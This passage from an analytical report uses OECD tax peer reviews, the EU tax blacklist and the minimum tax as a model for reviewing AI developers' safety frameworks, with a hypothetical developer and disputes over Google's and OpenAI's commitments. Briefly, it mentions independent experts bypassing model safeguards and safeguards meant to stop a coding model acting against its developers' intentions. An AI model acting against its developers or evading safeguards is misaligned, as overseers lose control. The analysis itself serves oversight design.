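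Members don't seem to block publication of findings about themselves, at least when the findings are as mild as usual. India, Malaysia and Viet Nam have received the same recommendation in every report since the one for 2017, and all three have let the reports be published. To block its own two pages, a member would have to delay a volume that covers more than a hundred others, and it can put its objections in the response printed with its section. It can also argue about the wording in June and August, when no other member is involved. It's impossible to tell from the published reports how often that works.

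With five or six AI developers under review, a company would be much less embarrassed to hold up everyone else's report, and the scheme's survival would depend more on each company's consent. A methodology for developers should state that the reviewed company may correct errors and publish a reply but may not vote on the findings.

### Reviews of disputes and country-by-country reports

The original procedure for Action 14, which covers settling tax disputes, had two stages. Reviewers first assessed a country's rules and how it applied them, then returned to see what it had done about the shortcomings. This gave the country time to change a law or hire staff, and it knew by what date other governments would ask about its progress.

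The OECD also used to invite companies to describe their experience of the authorities under review. The current procedure has no formal mechanism for this, according to EY (2023). A company can still complain about one tax authority to the other authority in the dispute, which may include the complaint in its own peer comments. If B ignores the software group's request to settle a dispute, for example, the group can complain to A. A's officials then decide whether to pass the complaint on, and they may have their own reasons to stay on good terms with B. The change makes the review simpler, but taxpayers, who know most about delays, no longer have a formal way to contribute directly.

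According to the OECD's *Tax dispute resolution*, countries with substantial experience of such disputes have had a full review every four years since January 2024. Countries with few cases get a simplified review, which is closer to technical assistance. Its stated aim is to help them build a stronger programme for future disputes.

For country-by-country reporting, a group drawn from two OECD working parties carries out the review. The OECD's *BEPS Action 13 on Country-by-Country Reporting* (2020) separates this review from one of whether the reporting standard itself needed changing. Because the two are separate, a delegate who thinks the standard is badly designed can still answer honestly about whether a country has implemented it, and a country can't excuse a missing law by attacking the policy. AI tests go out of date much faster than tax forms do, so AI developers would need both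 reviews, and would need to repeat the review of the standard often.

The OECD published the latest of these reviews in October 2026. It again depended on what governments submitted, covering the jurisdictions that provided relevant legislation or information.

### The Global Forum's visits and ratings

The Global Forum runs the most thorough of these reviews. For an in-depth review, expert assessors from other members work with a member of the secretariat and normally visit the country, where they can question the officials who handle requests and compare their answers with the written procedure. The Global Forum then gives the country one of four ratings, from Compliant to Non-Compliant. In a batch published in November 2024, for example, Azerbaijan was rated Compliant, Senegal Largely Compliant and Montenegro Partially Compliant (RegFollower, 2024).

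Some countries are reviewed in two stages, first on their laws and then, up to four years later, on their practice. This suits a country that has passed the necessary laws but has received too few requests for reviewers to judge how it handles them.

Between in-depth reviews, the Global Forum does desk-based monitoring of its members. Peers comment first and the country answers them in its self-assessment, whereas the Forum on Harmful Tax Practices takes these two steps in the opposite order. Starting with peer comments saves a round of letters and encourages the two sides to resolve problems directly, but it also lets the country see what others have reported before it commits itself. That would help a developer with something to hide, so an AI scheme would do better to collect the developer's account first.

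The secretariat analyses the answers and can refer difficult cases to an 11-member panel of experts. By June 2026 the panel had worked on 10 of the 39 completed country reports. Five of these involved possible problems, such as a country going back on earlier reforms, and the rest involved countries that wanted to stop reporting on their past recommendations. A review group then decides the status of each recommendation, and the full membership adopts the reports.

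In a desk review, the Global Forum may classify a recommendation as "provisionally addressed" when the country's account looks convincing but nobody has validated it in detail. If a country passes a missing law, the Global Forum closes the original recommendation and may issue a new one for the country to show that it applies the law. Of the 23 new recommendations in the 39 reports, 13 were of this type.

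A country can't improve its rating through desk monitoring alone. It has to request an in-depth review, because the Global Forum wants evidence as good as the evidence behind the original rating. But the Global Forum can lower a rating through desk monitoring if a country persistently fails to make progress.

Both practices would work well for AI. If Larkfield added a rule that its testers must use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, reviewers could close the finding about the missing rule and open another about whether the testers follow it. A better published rating would require someone to visit and check. Deciding what that visitor may see is much harder at a developer than at a tax office, where a visitor can learn a good deal from the staff and the case log.

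### Lighter reviews from 2026

Members began to discuss the burden of the reviews in Paris in May 2024 and adopted reductions in Cape Town in April 2025, according to RegFollower (2025). The OECD's *BEPS Minimum Standards* (2025) attributes the change to the maturity of the reviews and the wish to spare members undue work. This explanation has some merit, because by the 2024 review most members met every term on rulings, and asking them the same questions each January was producing little new information.

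The reviews of tax rulings are therefore becoming less frequent, with a new interval of three years. The next round, in 2027, is a shorter first step that covers only 2025 and 2026, according to the OECD's *Countering harmful tax practices* (2025). The following round is due in 2030 and will cover 2027 to 2029, according to EY's summary of the revised methodology. The calendar within a review year stays much the same.

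Countries with a complete legal and administrative framework will answer a simplified questionnaire, mainly about statistics. New members, countries that have changed their rulings system and countries with outstanding recommendations must complete the standard one. A country can also request a review between rounds.

Moving away from annual reviews delays the public findings. Under the annual system, if B stopped sending rulings in January 2024, the public could read about it in December 2025, nearly two years later. If B stops in January 2027, it will not have to account for that year until January 2030, and the public may not see the finding until the end of 2030, almost four years after B stopped. A's tax officials may notice much sooner and can raise it with B directly.

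The 2025 changes also affected the other half of Action 5, which reviews special low-tax regimes. If B's 5 per cent rate were a special rate for royalties, for instance, the Forum would have to decide whether that regime was harmful. The Forum now starts by estimating how much profit shifting the regime is likely to cause, and reviews the legislation in full only if the estimate warrants it. The OECD reports that the Forum first used this approach in May 2026, at a meeting where it reached conclusions on 13 regimes. It found seven not harmful and kept six under review.

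Sorting cases by likely impact saves effort, and it is reasonable for tax because reviewers can see who qualifies for a regime before deciding how closely to study it. It would be riskier for AI, because the promised tests are often meant to find out how dangerous a model could be. A developer that could avoid a full review by predicting low risk would not have to test that prediction. A first filter for models would have to use something measurable beforehand, such as the computing power used in training.

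The three-year interval would suit AI even less, since Larkfield might release several models between rounds. Even the old annual calendar would be too slow, because a report on a model released in January would appear almost two years later, when many customers would have moved on to its successor. But much of that delay comes from waiting for the calendar year to end and then reviewing more than a hundred countries together. The time limits for B's answers, the peers' comments, B's remarks on the draft and the delegates' remarks total only 18 weeks. A secretariat that opened a separate review for each major release could keep all four steps and, allowing for drafting and approval, might still publish within about six months.

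## What the tax reviews have found and what they have missed

Most members pass most reviews. In the latest round on tax rulings, for 2024, 113 jurisdictions (81 per cent) met every requirement and the other 26 received a total of 46 recommendations, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Peers Advised 26 Countries to Improve Tax Ruling Exchanges* (2025).

Passing was easy for jurisdictions that could not issue relevant rulings. The totals add up only if the OECD counted all 29 of them among the 113 that passed. Without them, 84 of 110 passed, or 76 per cent.

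RegFollower reports that by 2025 members had made more than 58,000 exchanges of information about more than 26,000 rulings. These are counts of messages sent, and it is unknown how many of them led an auditor to a company like the software group.

The review of special low-tax regimes, the other half of Action 5, has produced a more tangible result. According to the OECD, the Forum on Harmful Tax Practices had reviewed 347 regimes by July 2026, and governments had abolished or were abolishing over 40 per cent of them. A government that abolishes a regime gives up something companies value, so this is better evidence of changed behaviour than a new procedure for sending templates. But the percentage counts every regime equally, regardless of how much money it sheltered or how many companies used it.

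Places without a corporate tax have no special regime to abolish, so the Forum checks whether they require companies to have substantial activities there. The OECD reported in February 2026 that most complied fully in the fifth annual check. Anguilla and the Turks and Caicos Islands needed substantial improvements and now face closer monitoring. If Country B had no corporate tax, the Forum would check that B enforced such a rule, but B's own officials would decide whether two employees were enough for 80 million dollars of profit.

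### Country-by-country reports, treaties and disputes

The OECD has reviewed country-by-country reporting nine times, most recently in October 2026. The 2025 review shows members' progress on each part of the standard. Dancau's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025* compares that review's figures with the previous year's.

| What the jurisdiction has | 2024 | 2025 |
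|---|---|---|
| A law that makes large groups file | 115 | over 120 |
| Agreements to exchange the reports | 93 | 101 |
| No action plan from the Global Forum to improve confidentiality | 99 | 107 |
| Sufficient measures to ensure appropriate use | 84 | 89 |

Appropriate use means officials may use the reports to decide whom to audit but may not calculate a tax bill directly from them. At least 30 jurisdictions had the law but had not yet satisfied reviewers on appropriate use. This matters most to a country that hosts only a subsidiary, because the parent company files its report elsewhere and the subsidiary's host country has to qualify to receive it.

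According to the OECD, the laws already cover almost all groups above the revenue threshold. The twenty or so members without such a law therefore leave a small gap in the collection of reports, and they bear most of the loss.

For Action 6, reviewers count the treaties that meet the standard. Members had 2,510 tax agreements in force in May 2023, about 850 of them with non-members, according to EY's *OECD releases sixth annual peer review report and revised peer review documents* (2024). Of the remaining 1,660 or so, more than 1,270 complied, or roughly three quarters. The total number of compliant agreements had grown by almost 30 per cent in a year.

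Most members that made these changes used the Multilateral Instrument, a single treaty that lets governments amend many bilateral treaties at once. It covers 102 jurisdictions and around 1,900 treaties, according to the OECD's *Steady progress in the implementation of the BEPS Action 6 minimum standard* (2024). Reviewers told some members, including wealthy ones such as Germany, Italy and Sweden, to complete the steps that would bring the instrument into effect for their treaties. These are still the latest full results, since members have moved to a five-year cycle and the next review starts in 2028.

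Reviews of dispute settlement don't produce a comparable total. The OECD published reports on 36 jurisdictions in June 2025, according to RegFollower. A count of passes would mean little, because a country can have all the right rules and still take years to resolve a case.

### Seven developing countries

The totals also don't show which members fail year after year. Mosquera Valderrama, a tax scholar at Leiden University, followed seven developing countries through their reviews in *Throughput Legitimacy of the Peer Review Process of the Four BEPS Minimum Standards* (2024). None belonged to the OECD or the G20 when OECD and G20 governments wrote the standards. She compared the published reports on tax rulings for 2017 to 2021 and those on treaties and country-by-country reporting for 2018 to 2022. For disputes, she had only Viet Nam's review, because the other six countries had obtained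 deferrals.

The study relies on published documents and does not attempt a representative sample. It shows what happened to these seven countries but can rarely explain why. Her findings on tax rulings come to this:

| Country | Questionnaires returned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Peru | 5 of 5 | No recommendations in any year |
| Costa Rica | 5 of 5 | No recommendations from 2019 |
| Jamaica | 4 of 5 | No recommendations from 2018 |
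| Viet Nam | 4 of 5 | The same recommendation every year |
| Cameroon | 1 of 2 | Passed in 2018, then left the reviews because it could not issue rulings |
| Sri Lanka | 1 of 5 | Passed in 2021 |
| Congo | 1 of 5 | General recommendations every year |

The seven countries left 11 of 32 questionnaires unanswered. Congo and Sri Lanka accounted for eight of the 11. When a country didn't answer, the Forum worked from public information and could recommend little beyond setting up a legal framework and a way of identifying rulings.

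Sri Lanka returned its first questionnaire for the 2021 review and went from general recommendations to full compliance. It had never issued a relevant ruling, so it had exchanged nothing. Much the same had happened with Cameroon and Jamaica in 2018. Each passed after answering the questionnaire, having previously failed without answering it, and neither had issued a relevant ruling. In all three cases, it is hard to tell whether the country had improved its system or only described it for the first time.

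These passes were correct under the terms of reference, which require a country to be ready to exchange rulings. But nobody had seen the systems work. An AI developer could also pass without having had to act on its promises. Suppose Larkfield promises to withhold any model that exceeds its threshold for biological weapons, and no model ever does. A reviewer can confirm that the rule exists and that somebody has the authority to enforce it, but can't know whether Larkfield would withhold a model if that meant giving up the revenue. A review of developers should therefore have a separate result for promises that a developer has not yet had to keep.

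Viet Nam repeatedly received the recommendation to complete the templates for all relevant rulings and send them on time. It answered the first four questionnaires but did not return the fifth. The advice was specific and did not require a new treaty or much money, but repeating it had no visible effect.

Reviewers learned much more about Viet Nam's handling of tax disputes, including problems they could hardly have found in the text of a law. Eleven countries commented, and eight of them had dealt with Viet Nam on actual cases. They reported trouble getting its position papers, which set out an authority's view of a dispute, and getting replies to their own. Viet Nam's negotiators also needed the finance ministry's approval to settle some cases.

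The record on country-by-country reporting was poor. Cameroon asked the OECD for technical help, received it from late 2017, and still had no reporting law in the 2022 review. Jamaica also had none after five reviews, although a Jamaican tax official had by then become co-chair of the Inclusive Framework. Only Costa Rica and Peru had activated the exchange of reports with other countries, and Costa Rica had chosen to send reports but not receive them.

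### Italy's comment on Congo

Mosquera Valderrama found that only three peers, Indonesia, Italy and Japan, commented on the seven countries' treaties, and all their comments were reassuring. Congo had three tax treaties, with France, Italy and Mauritius, and none met the standard. Italy told the reviewers that its treaty with Congo "did not give rise to material treaty shopping concerns for Italy". The OECD then recommended that Congo make a plan for its treaties with other members, which Mosquera Valderrama identifies as those with France and Mauritius. She infers that Italy's reply was enough to decide the reviewers' recommendation on the Italian treaty.

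It is sensible to ask Italy, because a treaty that nobody abuses is a low priority and Congo has few officials to renegotiate it. But Italy spoke only about its own concerns. A company that used the treaty to avoid tax in Congo would cost Congo money, and Italy might never notice.

An AI review would have this problem whenever reviewers asked one developer whether another's safeguards caused it any trouble. A competitor might honestly report no concerns about Larkfield's biology test, because the people at risk from a bad test are not the competitor's customers or staff. A lack of complaints from competitors is therefore very weak evidence about harm to the public.

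### Reasons that stay confidential

Mosquera Valderrama's main complaint is that the reports omit the reasons a country falls short, so nobody can hold the country, its reviewers or the secretariat to account. Readers can learn that Cameroon has no reporting law, for example, but not whether it lacks staff, disagrees with the standard or has more urgent business in parliament. They also can't learn what the OECD did about it.

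She goes further and calls the reports inconclusive on whether countries are implementing the standards at all. That seems too strong, since her own tables show which countries lacked a law or an agreement. But the reports don't explain why the gaps persist, which a government or donor would need to know in order to help.

Her charge about transparency concerns the rule that questionnaires, peer comments and drafts stay confidential. The OECD's document on dispute reviews calls strict confidentiality "essential to the credibility" of the process. The more persuasive argument is that confidentiality encourages candour. An official may admit to other governments that a regional office has been losing files, but would probably not put that in writing if a newspaper could print it. Peers may also complain more freely about a treaty partner in private.

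Neither the OECD's rules nor the study offers evidence that confidentiality has this effect. The questionnaires were confidential, yet a third of those in the study were never returned. Lack of staff is a more likely explanation than fear of publicity, so the missing replies don't refute the argument, but they do show that confidentiality alone doesn't ensure a reply.

The need for candour can justify keeping a draft or a peer's complaint private, but it can't easily justify withholding a one-line explanation of why a law is missing, since the country could write that explanation itself. In an AI review, Larkfield could keep its test questions secret and still have to state publicly why it had missed a deadline.

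Mosquera Valderrama points out that developing countries rarely comment on other countries. She suggests they may lack the staff or find the deadlines too short. Some have barely begun to issue rulings, yet they are supposed to help assess countries that have long issued them. Reviewers didn't formally seek the views of business or civil society groups on country-by-country reporting. Taxpayers could contribute to the early dispute reviews but seldom did, and only one contributed in Israel's case.

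Decisions at the top may be no more open. Mosquera Valderrama cites a study of lower-income countries in the tax negotiations by Christensen, Hearson and Randriamanalina, in which an official from one such country described the full meeting of members as a place where the dish has already been cooked and it's too late to ask for salt. The official was talking about negotiations in general, so the remark is only indirect evidence about peer review. The OECD acknowledged in 2021 that countries with limited capacity struggled to keep up, and since 2022 one of the two co-chairs has come from outside the OECD and the G20.

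### Whether the reviews caused the reforms

The figures support the claim that most members adopted the required laws, but they don't show that peer review was the cause. Nearly every member goes through the same reviews, so there is no obvious comparison group, and governments had other reasons to act. When they joined, they promised to adopt the standards. They also needed a reporting law and an agreement before they could receive other countries' reports. The Multilateral Instrument made treaties easier to amend, and some governments were worried about sanctions from outside the Inclusive Framework.

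Of the seven countries, Costa Rica offers the strongest evidence that peer review works. In 2017 reviewers told it to identify the ultimate parent of each company that received a ruling and to train the officials who filled in the templates. It received the same advice in 2018 and passed in 2019. But Costa Rica later joined the OECD, and Peru, the other diligent country, is a candidate. Mosquera Valderrama suggests that both may have acted because they wanted to join. Viet Nam got equally specific advice and did not act on it. Perhaps a review mostly helps governments that already want to comply, though two or three countries are too few to tell.

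Comparing the reviewed parts of the BEPS package with the unreviewed parts might help show whether reviews work. The unreviewed parts include guidance on making taxpayers and their advisers disclose avoidance schemes. Mandatory reporting of such schemes has declined, according to *Indicator deep dive* (Michel 2026), an analysis for the campaign group Tax Justice Network. Use of an unreviewed measure therefore fell while use of the reviewed ones grew, as one would expect if reviews worked. But governments had selected the four reviewed measures, known as the minimum standards, because inaction on them would hurt other countries, and they might have kept those promises better even without reviews.

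Research on other international bodies gives some idea of when peers exert pressure. In *Fears of Peers?*, which Mosquera Valderrama cites, Carraro, Conzelmann and Jongen (2019) surveyed and interviewed participants in five peer reviews among states, and found that perceived pressure varied from one review to another. The best explanations were the design of the review and whether participants accepted pressure as a legitimate part of it. Policy area, host organisation and the expertise of those involved did not explain the variation. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because the founders of a new scheme can choose its design. But the study measured perceived pressure, which may not lead a government to change its laws.

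If reviews drove the changes to treaties, progress should slow now that the full Action 6 review takes place every five years. This may provide a rough test of the reviews' effect, but the result would be hard to interpret because the remaining treaties are probably the most difficult to amend and the secretariat still helps the countries concerned.

### Whether companies shift less profit

Compliance by governments matters mainly because it is supposed to change what companies do. The best place to look for an effect is the 750 million euro threshold, since companies just above it must file country-by-country reports and otherwise similar companies just below it need not. Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, compared multinationals based in the European Union on either side of the threshold, and also compared how their taxes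 changed after the rule took effect.

Joshi found that the rule raised the effective tax rate of the companies it covered, the share of their profit they pay in tax, by one to two percentage points. She found only limited evidence that they shifted less profit. An increase of that size would add one or two million dollars to the software group's tax on its 100 million dollars of profit, compared with the 16 million it had saved by moving the trademark and code.

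This is fairly good evidence that the reporting rule had an effect, but not evidence about peer review, because Joshi tested what happened once companies had to file. The reviews could have contributed to that effect only if they had caused governments to adopt the rule or enforce it better.

Wier and Zucman (2022), in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2019*, estimated that the share of multinational profits booked in tax havens stayed at around 37 per cent from 2015 to 2019, while the tax lost to profit shifting rose from 9 to 10 per cent of global corporate tax revenue. Governments adopted dozens of new laws and passed reviews of them during this period, but profit shifting did not visibly shrink. These estimates don't show that BEPS failed, because profit shifting might have grown faster without the reforms and several of the rules had barely taken effect by 2019.

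Similarly, AI developers could comply fully with the required procedures while the number of dangerous models on the market grew, for instance because models were improving faster than safeguards. Finding out whether a review scheme made AI safer would require tracking something outside the scheme, such as serious incidents or how long independent experts take to bypass a model's safeguards.

### What a 90 per cent pass rate can mean

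Suppose reviewers examine 100 model releases from several developers and report that 90 met the terms of reference. Each row of the table describes a situation that would produce this result.

| Situation | Releases that broke the terms | Breaches the reviewers found | Reported passes | Passes without an adequate safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real compliance | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Weak detection | 50 | 10 | 90 | 40 |
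| Easy criteria | 10 | 10 | 90 | 40 |

Under real compliance, the terms require a demanding test, most developers run it, and reviewers catch every developer that doesn't. With weak detection, the terms are just as demanding, but half the releases break them and reviewers notice only one breach in five. With easy criteria, the terms require only that a developer run some test before release. Ninety releases meet this requirement, 40 of them with a test too weak to reveal a dangerous ability.

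If reviewers never accuse an innocent developer, the reported pass rate is 1 − *b* × *d*, where *b* is the share of releases that break the terms and *d* is the share of those breaches that reviewers find. With real compliance, where 10% of releases break the terms and reviewers find every breach, the pass rate is 1 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.90. With weak detection, where 50% break the terms and reviewers find only 20% of the breaches, it is 1 − 0.50 × 0.20, which is also 0.90. The pass rate depends only on the product of *b* and *d*, and the formula does not include the quality of the criteria.

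The 81 per cent figure for tax rulings probably reflects a mix of real compliance, easy passes and missed breaches. Members made tens of thousands of exchanges, so much of the compliance is real. Some jurisdictions passed easily, including the 29 that could not issue rulings. Nobody knows how many breaches the reviewers missed, because the secretariat never sees the files.

A rising pass rate may mean that developers are improving, or that they have learned which answers satisfy the secretariat. The rate would also rise if members loosened a deadline or if tired secretariat staff asked fewer questions.

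Reviewers could find out more by re-examining a random sample of the passes in much greater depth. If they picked 10 of the 90 and had enough access to detect any breach, they would find none if all 90 passes reflected real compliance. If weak detection had let 40 breaches through, they would expect to find four or five, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1 in 500. A scheme could carry out 10 such examinations even if it could never carry out 100.

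The second review would not show that the criteria were too easy if reviewers only checked them again, because all 90 releases did meet them. Someone would have to ask whether each test was good enough to find the danger, and try a better one on the model itself.

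## What happens to a participant that falls short or stays out

A government that fails a BEPS review receives a published recommendation, which the next review repeats if the government hasn't acted. The Inclusive Framework can't fine a member or bar its officials from senior posts for falling short. A Jamaican official co-chaired the Framework although Jamaica had fallen short.

The heavier consequences come from outside the review process, mostly from the European Union. Its finance ministers keep a list of "non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes", better known as the EU tax blacklist, based partly on OECD reviewers' findings.

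### How a finding reaches the EU list

The Code of Conduct Group, a committee of senior officials from the member states and the European Commission, screens non-EU countries and proposes changes to the list, normally twice a year. PwC's *Overview of defensive tax measures in EU Member States* (2022) summarises the main criteria, and the Council of the EU's *Code of Conduct Group (Business Taxation)* (2026) describes how the Group applies them. For most criteria, the Group adopts the result of another body's review.

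| EU criterion | What a country needs | Evidence the EU uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Automatic exchange of data on bank accounts | Global Forum review |
| 1.2 | Proper answers to other countries' requests for tax information | Global Forum rating of at least Largely Compliant |
| 1.3 | Participation in the OECD's convention on mutual assistance in tax | Signature and ratification |
| 2.1 | No harmful tax regimes | Action 5 review, plus the EU's own assessments |
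| 2.2 | Real business activity behind profits booked in places with no corporate tax | Action 5 review, plus the EU's own monitoring of funds and partnerships |
| 3.1 | Commitment to the four BEPS minimum standards | Membership of the Inclusive Framework |
| 3.2 | Working country-by-country reporting | Action 13 review |

A government therefore risks much more by failing some of the four standards than others. A harmful tax regime or a missing reporting law can put a country on the EU's list. The EU asks only for a commitment on treaty shopping and tax disputes, and its criteria don't use the review of tax rulings. India and Malaysia fail that review every year and are not on the list.

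The Group doesn't pursue every failure on country-by-country reporting either. It asks for a commitment only if reviewers made a general recommendation to the country and at least one multinational above the revenue threshold has its parent company there. In April 2026 it agreed to ask 14 countries whether they had such a company. This is sensible because a small state gains little from passing a law that applies to none of its companies.

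When the Group does pursue a failure, it usually writes to the government and asks it to promise reform by a set date. If the government agrees, the country goes on a second list, the grey list, while the Group monitors it.

### From finding to listing in the Turks and Caicos Islands

The EU has twice blacklisted the Turks and Caicos Islands, a British territory without a corporate tax. The Council of the EU's *Code of Conduct Group report to the Council on the update* (2026) traces the history. In 2021 the OECD's Forum on Harmful Tax Practices urged the islands to enforce their rule that companies must have real activities there. After a letter from the EU's Code of Conduct Group, the government promised in January 2022 to fix the problems. The next review found that they persisted, so the EU blacklisted the islands in October 2022. A year later the Forum reported some appropriate action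 but said improvements were still needed. The EU accepted this and removed the islands in February 2024, but it has since put them back on the list.

In November 2025 the Forum urged the islands to take further action against companies that broke the rule and to impose sanctions where appropriate. The EU calls this kind of recommendation "hard" because it indicates significant deficiencies, and treats it as a failure of criterion 2.2. A "soft" recommendation only encourages improvement. The Group settled its proposal on 28 January 2026, before the Inclusive Framework had approved the finding, and EU ministers relisted the islands on 17 February. The islands' record suggests that listing a country can prompt enough reform to get it removed from the list, but that the reform may not last.

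Viet Nam did not act on years of repeated recommendations on tax rulings. In October 2025 the EU group agreed to request a ministerial commitment on country-by-country reporting, and Viet Nam sent one less than eight weeks later. The EU still blacklisted it in February 2026 because the Global Forum had rated it Non-Compliant on answering requests for information. By October it had carried out reforms and obtained a new review, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tax blacklist shrinks as Panama and Vietnam exit after reforms* (2026), and the EU moved it to the grey list. The reforms concern a different standard and still have to pass that review, but Viet Nam seems to have responded faster to the threat of consequences than to repeated recommendations.

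Other governments have acted just before an EU decision. Fiji signed the convention on mutual assistance on 15 January 2026, the day a subgroup met to prepare the February list. Samoa abolished its harmful offshore regime five days later. Both came off the list. But Samoa had been on it since December 2017, so its case is clearer evidence that the deadline affected when it acted than that the list is effective.

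### What a listing costs

The direct cost to a government is small. A blacklisted country can't receive money from the European Fund for Sustainable Development, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes updated* (2026). Most of the pressure instead falls on companies that do business there, because EU members have undertaken to apply at least one of four defensive measures:

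- refusing tax deductions for payments to the listed country;
- charging withholding tax on such payments;
- taxing a parent company on profits that its subsidiary keeps there;
- limiting tax exemptions for dividends from there.

Suppose Country A is an EU member and Country B is on the list. If A refuses the deduction for the software group's royalty of 80 million dollars, it taxes the full 100 million of profit and collects 25 million. B still collects its 4 million, so the group pays 29 million in total. That is 20 million more than before the listing and 4 million more than if it had kept the trademark in A. This gives the group a reason to move the trademark back, and gives B a reason to reform before that happens.

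In practice, the measures vary between member states. PwC (2021) counted 22 EU states that had adopted or proposed at least one of them by January 2021, up from nine in November 2020. In Luxembourg, the list now affects deductions for interest and royalties, what companies must declare in their tax returns and which cross-border arrangements they must disclose, according to TTT's *T&T Off Revised EU Blacklist*. In December 2025, EU ministers were still encouraging the Group to evaluate how well these measures work.

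Listed governments complain of damage. Caribbean National Weekly reported that when Trinidad and Tobago left the list in February 2026 after more than eight years, its prime minister said blacklisting had constrained investment and weakened confidence in the financial system. She was also taking credit for the removal, so she had a reason to stress the damage.

### Who is on the list now

Since its revision of 9 October 2026, the EU's blacklist has contained eight jurisdictions, down from 17 in 2017: American Samoa, Anguilla, Guam, Palau, Russia, the Turks and Caicos Islands, the US Virgin Islands and Vanuatu. Another ten are on the grey list, including Panama, Türkiye and Viet Nam. Greenland, Jordan and Morocco are on the grey list because they promised to fix their country-by-country reporting in time for the OECD's 2026 review. The OECD published that review ten days after the October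 revision, so the results can't affect the EU's listings until the next revision, due in February 2027.

Apart from Russia, the jurisdictions on the EU blacklist are small. Türkiye, a much larger economy, had until the end of 2020 to start exchanging bank account data with every EU member, and it still doesn't do so with one of them. The EU Council has repeatedly expressed regret about this in its conclusions but has left Türkiye on the grey list. By contrast, it blacklisted the Turks and Caicos Islands nine months after they made their promise.

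Three of the eight are US territories, but the United States is not listed. Simmons & Simmons notes that the EU regards the United States as meeting the conditions on information exchange, although the country has not ratified the protocol that updated the convention. EU members are exempt from the list, and the Code of Conduct Group reviews their tax regimes separately.

### Countries that never agreed to the standards

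A country that stays out of the Inclusive Framework can still be reviewed. The OECD allows members to identify "jurisdictions of relevance", whose compliance is necessary for a level playing field. Members inform such a jurisdiction of the standards, invite it to commit to them and review it. Otherwise a country with, say, a 5 per cent tax regime could stay outside, keep that regime and attract the business that members had given up.

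Kingma objects that this pushes standards on countries that have not agreed to them at all. Countries that joined after 2015 had at least accepted the standards, though they had no say in the text. The EU's criterion 3.1 strengthens the objection. The EU first listed Samoa in 2017, partly for failing that criterion, and dropped this ground after Samoa joined the Inclusive Framework. Joining is formally voluntary, but a small country that depends on foreign finance may feel it has little choice.

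A loses the same revenue whether or not B consented, but the objection does weaken the claim that B is breaking a promise. A fair report on an outsider would distinguish between causing a loss and breaking a promise. The objection also helps explain why many developing countries have turned to the United Nations, where governments are negotiating a tax convention meant to give those countries more say. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes the planned convention as an umbrella agreement with separate protocols on taxing cross-border services and on tax disputes.

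An AI review would face the same choice about a developer that refused to join. Reviewers could assess its published framework and test reports without its cooperation, as long as they labelled the result an outside assessment. They could again use computing power to decide which companies to assess, and those companies should have a say in the next revision of the criteria. Otherwise they might set up a rival scheme with easier terms.

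### A finding that moves money by itself

The global minimum tax is separate from the four minimum standards, and no member has to adopt it. It is meant to make large multinationals pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If they pay less in one country, a government can charge a top-up tax for the difference.

Suppose the software group is large enough to fall under the tax and has its parent company in A. It pays 4 million dollars in tax on its 80 million of profit in B, or 5 per cent. At 15 per cent the tax would be 12 million, so the top-up is 8 million, ignoring a small allowance for staff and equipment. B can collect the 8 million itself if it has a domestic top-up tax that meets the agreed rules. If it doesn't, A can collect it from the parent company. If A doesn't have the necessary law either, other countries where the group operates can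 collect it.

B therefore saves the group no money by leaving the tax uncollected. If reviewers decide that B's top-up tax doesn't qualify, A no longer has to give full credit for it. That gives the finding much more force than an ordinary recommendation, without anyone having to blacklist B.

Countries can currently obtain a temporary "transitional qualified status" through a simplified procedure that relies largely on their own account of their laws. The Bahamas, Kenya, Kuwait and Oman obtained it for their domestic top-up taxes in May 2026 (EY, 2026). The Inclusive Framework is now preparing full legislative reviews and will write terms of reference and a methodology for them. According to EY (2026), reviewers will check whether each country's law produces outcomes consistent with the model rules, so countries can word their laws differently.

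### The American exemption

In 2025 the US administration rejected other countries' right to charge top-up taxes on American groups, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that charged them. In June, the G7 governments agreed to seek an exemption, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The OECD released a package containing the exemption on 5 January 2026. EY's *OECD releases Side-by-Side Package on Pillar Two Global Minimum Tax* (2026) describes the package's four new safe harbours, which are rules that spare qualifying groups some or all of the tax or paperwork.

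Under the main exemption, a group with an American parent no longer owes top-up tax to A or to any other country that would have taxed what B left untaxed. B's own top-up tax still applies. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) points out that B can't exempt only American groups, because a discriminatory tax risks losing its qualified status. Such a tax might not even count as tax paid when other countries calculate what a group owes.

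This safeguard is useful but incomplete. B could abolish its top-up tax for everyone. If the software group's parent were in A, A would then collect the 8 million dollars. If the parent were American, no country would collect it through the top-up system, and B would be more attractive to the group. Whether B would gain depends largely on how many of its multinationals are American.

The United States had an argument on the merits, since it has its own minimum tax on American companies' foreign profits. The package also sets conditions that other countries may try to meet. But the United States was the only country with this status when the package came out, and few others could have credibly threatened retaliation. A voluntary AI review would be open to the same pressure, because it would be much less useful without the largest developer. Its founders could make a special deal harder to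 get by agreeing beforehand to grant exemptions only under published conditions open to every participant.

### When a developer appears to break its framework

So far, outsiders who think an AI developer broke a safety commitment have mostly had to make the case themselves, and the developer has usually been able to dispute what it promised. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaching the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and no body had the authority to decide who was right.

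A dispute with more serious legal implications arose in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as having high cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards to prevent such a model from acting against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI said it had followed its framework, but called the wording ambiguous. It said the safeguards were required only if the model could also operate autonomously for long periods, and that it had found no evidence that the model could.

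The Midas Project argued that this breached California's new law, SB 53. The state attorney general's office said it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have become public. The disagreement is largely about one sentence in a document that OpenAI both wrote and interprets. Reviewers with shared terms of reference could have settled what the sentence meant before the release, when neither side knew which reading would suit it.

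### Penalties under the new AI laws

SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it if they have annual revenue above 500 million dollars and a model trained with very large computing power. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, will impose similar duties from January 2027. The European Commission could not fine companies for breaching the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models until August 2026.

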